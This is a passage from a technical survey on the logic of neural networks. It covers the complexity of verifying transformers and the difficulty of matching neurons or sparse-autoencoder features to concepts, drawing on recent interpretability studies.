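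The theorem that provides the formula appears to need a further condition. The theorem uses formulas that begin with a box. A boxed formula is true for an input to a child network only if its content is true for every input that gives the same child output. Suppose a child network always outputs 1, and its parent outputs "yes" when the child's output minus x₂ is greater than ½. The parent then outputs "yes" for x₂ = 0 and "no" for x₂ = 1. But the child's output is the same in both cases, so the boxed formula has the same truth value in both and can't match the parent's output. This problem doesn't affect the first result, about reproducing the computation.

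We would learn little about a trained transformer even from a corrected theorem. The formula includes a list of every input of zeros and ones that the root network accepts, and the proof constructs the logical models by running the network on each of them. El Harzli and colleagues hope that comparing the formulas for typical inputs will reveal rules that people can understand. For graph networks, earlier work already provides a single formula that covers all graphs, but El Harzli and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for the networks with attention that they study.

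### Limits on verifying transformers

Verifiers for ReLU networks fix which neurons are active, which makes the network linear, so one linear program can cover all the inputs with that activation pattern. This method doesn't work with attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every other token, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the other tokens' values. Standard transformers use softmax for the conversion, which gives every token some weight. Because the weights depend on the input, the network stays nonlinear even when the active ReLU neurons are fixed.

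Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given encoder accepts any input at all:

| Type of encoder | Complexity |
|---|---|
| hard attention, exact arithmetic, inputs of any length | undecidable |
| the same, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| inputs of length at most n, time measured against n | NP-complete |
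| inputs of length at most n, time measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| numbers with a fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | in NEXPTIME |
| numbers with a fixed number of bits, any position codes | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

Undecidability doesn't depend on hard attention. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a proof that the question is also undecidable for softmax transformers with two layers and no positional encodings. The one-layer case is still open. The same paper shows that proving the absence of an unwanted output can be coNP-complete when inputs have limited length and arithmetic is finite. Its hard examples have two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, so attention alone can make verification hard.

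For some transformers, there is a logical description that covers inputs of every length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. They can translate any such transformer into linear temporal logic, which describes sequences with operators such as "at some earlier position". For example, the sequences ab, abab, ababab and so on are those in which

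- the last letter is b
- every b comes directly after an a
- every a except one at the start comes directly after a b.

The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer, and sometimes must be. This makes the description less useful and verification harder. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require an exponential amount of memory. Small transformers can count to numbers of the order of 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so the shortest accepted input may be about that long. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

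A transformer in use has a maximum input length and a fixed number format, so the undecidability results do not apply to it. In principle, one could check every input, but there are far too many. A verifier can instead use an incomplete method, which may fail to prove a true property. Sälzer and colleagues noted in 2024 that the existing verification methods for transformers were all incomplete, and Bollig wrote in 2026 that researchers had addressed the topic only "sparingly so far". There has been some progress on small transformers with fixed-size inputs. For example, α,β-CROWN can prove some properties of small vision transformers.

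## How are sets of neurons matched to concepts?

The logic of the previous sections takes as given which neurons stand for "bird", just as propositional logic takes as given what the letters A and B stand for. This makes its laws general. Cumulativity, for example, holds in every feed-forward on/off network, whatever its neurons stand for. But anyone who wants to learn about birds from a particular network has to match its neurons to concepts correctly.

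Suppose neurons 1 to 4 in the bird network stand for "bird", "penguin", "wings" and "flies". Given the weights, Prop({1}) = {1, 3, 4}. If someone swaps the first two labels by mistake, so that neuron 1 stands for "penguin" and neuron 2 for "bird", then penguin ⇒ flies is true in the network, because neuron 1 activates neuron 4. The calculation is correct, but the claim about penguins is false. The network still satisfies every rule of CL, so no verifier would detect the mistake.

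Real mistakes are usually less obvious. If the only black-and-white birds in the dataset are penguins, someone might call neuron 2 "penguin" when it responds to every black-and-white animal. The network would then fail to represent magpies as flying, as the earlier network that learned from orcas, zebras and pandas did.

### When does a network encode a body of knowledge?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, define what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base, which is a set of logical sentences. Their definition has three ingredients:

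- an encoding map, which assigns to each state of the network a set of truth assignments
- the states that the network settles in or keeps returning to
- a way of combining the sets for these states, usually union or intersection.

The result is a single set of truth assignments. The network is a "neural model" of the knowledge base if this set is not empty and every assignment in it makes the knowledge base true. A neural model is also a "semantic encoding" if every sentence that is true under all the assignments in the set follows from the knowledge base.

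Their example is the two-neuron network from earlier that ends up alternating between both neurons on and both off. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a weight of −1 to itself and a weight of −1.5 to the other. When both are on, each total is 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both turn off. When both are off, each total is 2, so both turn on. If only one is on, its total is 1 and the other's is 0.5, so both are on at the next step.

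If the neurons stand for A and B, with "on" meaning true, the two recurring states are "A and B are both true" and "A and B are both false". Their union contains exactly the assignments that make (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) true, so the network is a semantic encoding of this sentence. A network that always settled with both neurons on would only be a neural model of the sentence, because A would be true in that network but does not follow from the sentence.

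Whether a network encodes a knowledge base depends on the encoding map. If the map is unrestricted, a network with a single stable state encodes any consistent knowledge base, because we can let that state stand for all the assignments that make the knowledge base true. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to the philosopher John Searle's argument that, if we may match physical states to computational ones however we like, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar.

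The simplest restriction is to give each proposition its own neuron and read "on" and "off" the same way for all of them. This rules out reading "off" as "true" for B alone, which would make the two-neuron network encode the claim that exactly one of A and B is true. But we could still swap bird and penguin. d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that there are no general conditions yet for when an encoding map is relevant to a dataset.

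### Training as encoding

d'Avila Garcez and Odense also apply the definition to deep learning. Each labelled image in a training set becomes a sentence such as "image 17 shows a cat", and the training set becomes a knowledge base. The network's input determines which image the sentence is about, and its output determines whether the sentence is true. A classifier that fits all its training data is then a neural model of that data. Logic alone does not favour any particular labels for new images. Networks generalize because they tend to give similar inputs similar labels, which is a statistical assumption.

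Since trained networks rarely satisfy a knowledge base exactly, the paper introduces measures of fidelity, which range from 0 to 1. One treats outputs as probabilities, so if three output neurons have values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the network's fidelity to Y₁ ∧ Y₂ ∧ ¬Y₃ is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense also consider when it helps to add background knowledge, such as the fact that a rotated cat is still a cat. If adding the knowledge only rules out training results that violate it, and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, the correct result becomes more likely. For example, it becomes four times as likely if a quarter of training runs would have satisfied the knowledge anyway. They concede that in practice, adding knowledge can also change the course of training unpredictably and make the correct result less likely.

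This framework does not define what hidden neurons mean. That is reasonable for a classifier, where people supply the inputs and the labels, but it leaves open what a hidden neuron like "wings" stands for.

### Observing the whole system

In *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, Hornischer proposes to specify networks as dynamical systems, each consisting of a set of possible states and a rule T that takes each state to the next. The specification of T plays the role of an ordinary program's source code. In Hornischer's example, the system is the training process. A state contains the current weights and the batches of data still to come, and T uses the next batch to update the weights.

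A proposition is a set of states that we can identify by a finite observation, such as "with its current weights, the network classifies this image correctly". The conditional φ → ψ means that whenever we observe φ now, we observe ψ next.

In the bird network, we could let T update wings and flies once and leave bird and penguin unchanged. If wings is on and penguin is off, then flies is on at the next step, so this conditional is valid. But "bird on and penguin off" does not guarantee that flies is on at the next step, because activity has to reach wings first. Hornischer's conditional is therefore strict and covers a single step, whereas bird ⇒ flies is defeasible and concerns the state the network settles into.

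Hornischer wants to connect descriptions of the steps a system takes, the function it computes and the properties it has, as computer scientists have done for programs. We can observe that a network classifies inputs correctly without mapping its neurons to concepts. But to claim that it represents wings, we still have to link some of its states to wings.

### Fitting a formula to a neuron

To interpret a neuron in a trained network, researchers record what activates it and search for a concept that describes those inputs. Compositional explanations, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, describe neurons with logical formulas such as "(cat and white) or dog". The method needs images in which every pixel is labeled with the concepts it shows. An image network typically applies the same neuron at many positions, so we can mark the positions where its activation lies in a chosen range. A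 program then searches for the formula that best matches these positions.

The usual score is the number of positions where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a neuron is active at 100 positions, a formula is true at 150, and both hold at 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

Real neurons mostly score lower. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses an image model to label the pixels, so users can choose any list of concepts. It explains 512 neurons in a scene-recognition network, using formulas with up to three concepts. For the highest range of activations, the average score was 0.079, compared with 0.070 when people had labelled the pixels. On average, the formulas covered 21% of the positions where the neuron was in this range, and the neuron was in this range at 14%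 of the positions where a formula was true. These figures come from the same images used to choose the formulas, so predictions for new images are unlikely to be better.

The choice of concepts and images strongly affects the labels. When La Rosa and Gilpin used a dataset of everyday scenes to label a network trained to recognize bird species, the labels for the highest activations included "pool table", with a score of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high, but neither concept is related to the network's task. Even for the scene network, formulas based on human and automatic pixel labels shared only 56% of their concepts at the highest activations.

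Better search improves scores only slightly. Earlier programs kept only a few promising candidates at each step, so they could miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula within the usual limits on form and length. In three networks, 9%, 23% and 39% of the earlier formulas were not optimal, but the average score for the affected neurons rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in one network and by even less in the others.

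One of their examples also shows that a formula can imply something that can't be tested on the dataset. The older search described a neuron as responding to "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the new algorithm returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains none, so both formulas have the same score. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the new formula, but it also implies, without evidence, that the neuron would respond to a ball pit in a dining room.

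### Deducing labels from an ontology

An ontology is a formal hierarchy of concepts. A program can use one to deduce, for instance, that an image of a duvet is an image of bedding. In "concept induction", researchers collect images that activate a neuron strongly and images that hardly activate it. A program then uses an ontology to search for a description that applies to the strongly activating images but not to the others.

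*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) labelled 64 hidden neurons of a network that recognizes ten kinds of scenes. It then tested each label on new images from a Google search for that label. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, and 32 of the 64 passed. For 29 of these, a smaller set of new images also activated the neuron significantly more strongly than images for other labels did.

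If an image shows the concept, the neuron will probably be active, but an active neuron is a much less reliable sign that the image shows the concept. For 19 of the 32 neurons, the median activation on images for other labels was above zero, which means that at least half of those images activated the neuron too. For example, one of the "skyscraper" neurons was active on every skyscraper image in the smaller set, with a median activation of 2.94, but its median on other images was still 0.81. If we interpret this ReLU neuron as on/off and read any activation above zero as "skyscraper", we will often be wrong. A higher threshold for "active" would separate the groups better but miss some skyscrapers.

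Object names may also be a poor way to describe many neurons. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) instead used measurable properties of image patches, such as edges and texture. They tested 48,013 neuron-property pairs on held-out images and confirmed 27.4%. The average confirmation rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep layers, perhaps because deep neurons respond to more complex patterns than texture. A confirmed pair shows a reliable difference in activation, but not necessarily an accurate prediction for each image.

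### Sparse features

In language models, researchers often extract new units instead of interpreting the neurons themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train on the activations x of one layer. It computes a list of features

a = max(0, Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of biases, and then tries to reconstruct x from a. There are usually more features than neurons, but training penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The hope is that each feature has a single meaning.

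A language model can label the features automatically by reading texts that activate each feature and writing a description. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in new texts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines a version in which this second model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested such labels for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. On four collections of text, the average score for this kind of prediction was between 0.655 and 0.688, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels were therefore informative but far from accurate, even though the test compared random texts with those that activated the feature most strongly. When the model had to predict the strength of the activation at each token, its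 predictions had an average correlation of 0.567 to 0.705 with the actual values.

Scores for individual features are less reliable than these averages. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. A high score on one sample is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is right.

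In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat features and concepts as sets of inputs so that they can compare the two directly. They examined 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The inputs that activated this feature approximately matched the letter's tokens in only 5% of cases. For example, the feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing when this feature is active scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Testing a label on new inputs is therefore not enough if those inputs resemble the ones used to find the label.

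### When neurons and concepts do not match one to one

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. If a single neuron is the whole pattern for both "tiger" and "car", then tiger ⇒ car is true in the network simply because that neuron, given as input, stays on.

A set of neurons or features can match a concept better than a single one. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, three features respond to tigers and one of them also responds to cars, but all three are active together only for tigers. In an experiment with photographs, the best single feature for the tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 score of 0.446. This score combines the share of tench images that activate the feature with the share of activating images that show a tench. Requiring five features to be active at once raised the score to 0.768.

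However, some concepts do not correspond to any combination of this kind. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active at two points, it is also active everywhere between them. For example, suppose a concept applies to the numbers 0 and 2 but not to 1. Every feature active at both 0 and 2 is also active at 1, so requiring more features to be active does not exclude 1.

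We could also assign to each concept every feature that is active on all of its instances. More specific concepts then never have smaller patterns, as Leitgeb requires. But the pattern for "large and red" might not be the union of the patterns for "large" and "red", because some feature could be active on all large red things without being active on all large things or all red things. A concept might also get no features, if none is active on all of its instances.

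Conversely, one concept can be spread over many neurons. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons in the study by Sen Sarma and colleagues were labeled "snowy mountain". In one of the Gemma autoencoders, the main feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of these activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. If we used only the main feature to represent the letter, we would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the "s" in these tokens.

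### Would features obey the laws of Prop?

None of these studies tests whether the laws of Prop still hold when we replace neurons with extracted features, so the following is analysis. The proofs of the four laws assume only that each unit is on or off, that it stays on if the input switches it on, and that its state otherwise depends only on which units in earlier layers are on. The laws would therefore hold for any features that met these conditions, even if the features combined their inputs in a more complicated way than by adding weights.

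Sparse features do not generally meet these conditions, because the strength of an activation matters. Take three features in successive layers, where

b = 0.5a and c = max(0, b − 0.6).

Switching on a with strength 1 gives b strength 0.5 and leaves c off, so the result is {a, b}. Switching on both a and b with strength 1 gives c strength 0.4, so the result is {a, b, c}. This violates idempotence and cumulativity. The rule of cut also fails, since a ⇒ b and a ∧ b ⇒ c are true but a ⇒ c is false. The same failures occur with ordinary ReLU neurons, so graded activation causes them, not feature extraction.

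Extracting features with an autoencoder adds two problems. The autoencoder reconstructs a layer imperfectly, so later features may depend on information that no earlier feature contains. Some autoencoders also keep only the k strongest features active. If k is 1 and we switch on two features, only one stays active after the autoencoder processes the result, so even inclusion fails.

Recording which features are active together would not give us Prop either. The framework of Zhang and colleagues provides an operator that takes a set of features to all the features that are active whenever that whole set is. This operator satisfies inclusion and idempotence, but it is monotonic. We can compare it with Prop in the bird network by recording the four inputs that use only bird and penguin:

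| Starting set | Active whenever the starting set is | Prop |
|---|---|---|
| {bird} | {bird, wings} | {bird, wings, flies} |
| {wings} | {bird, wings} | {wings, flies} |

In the first row, the operator leaves out flies because of the exception for penguins. In the second, it includes bird, although wings does not activate bird. Finding out what a set of features activates requires switching them on and running the network. The same method could test cumulativity by switching on a set of features, adding some of the features it activates to the input, and checking whether the result stays the same.
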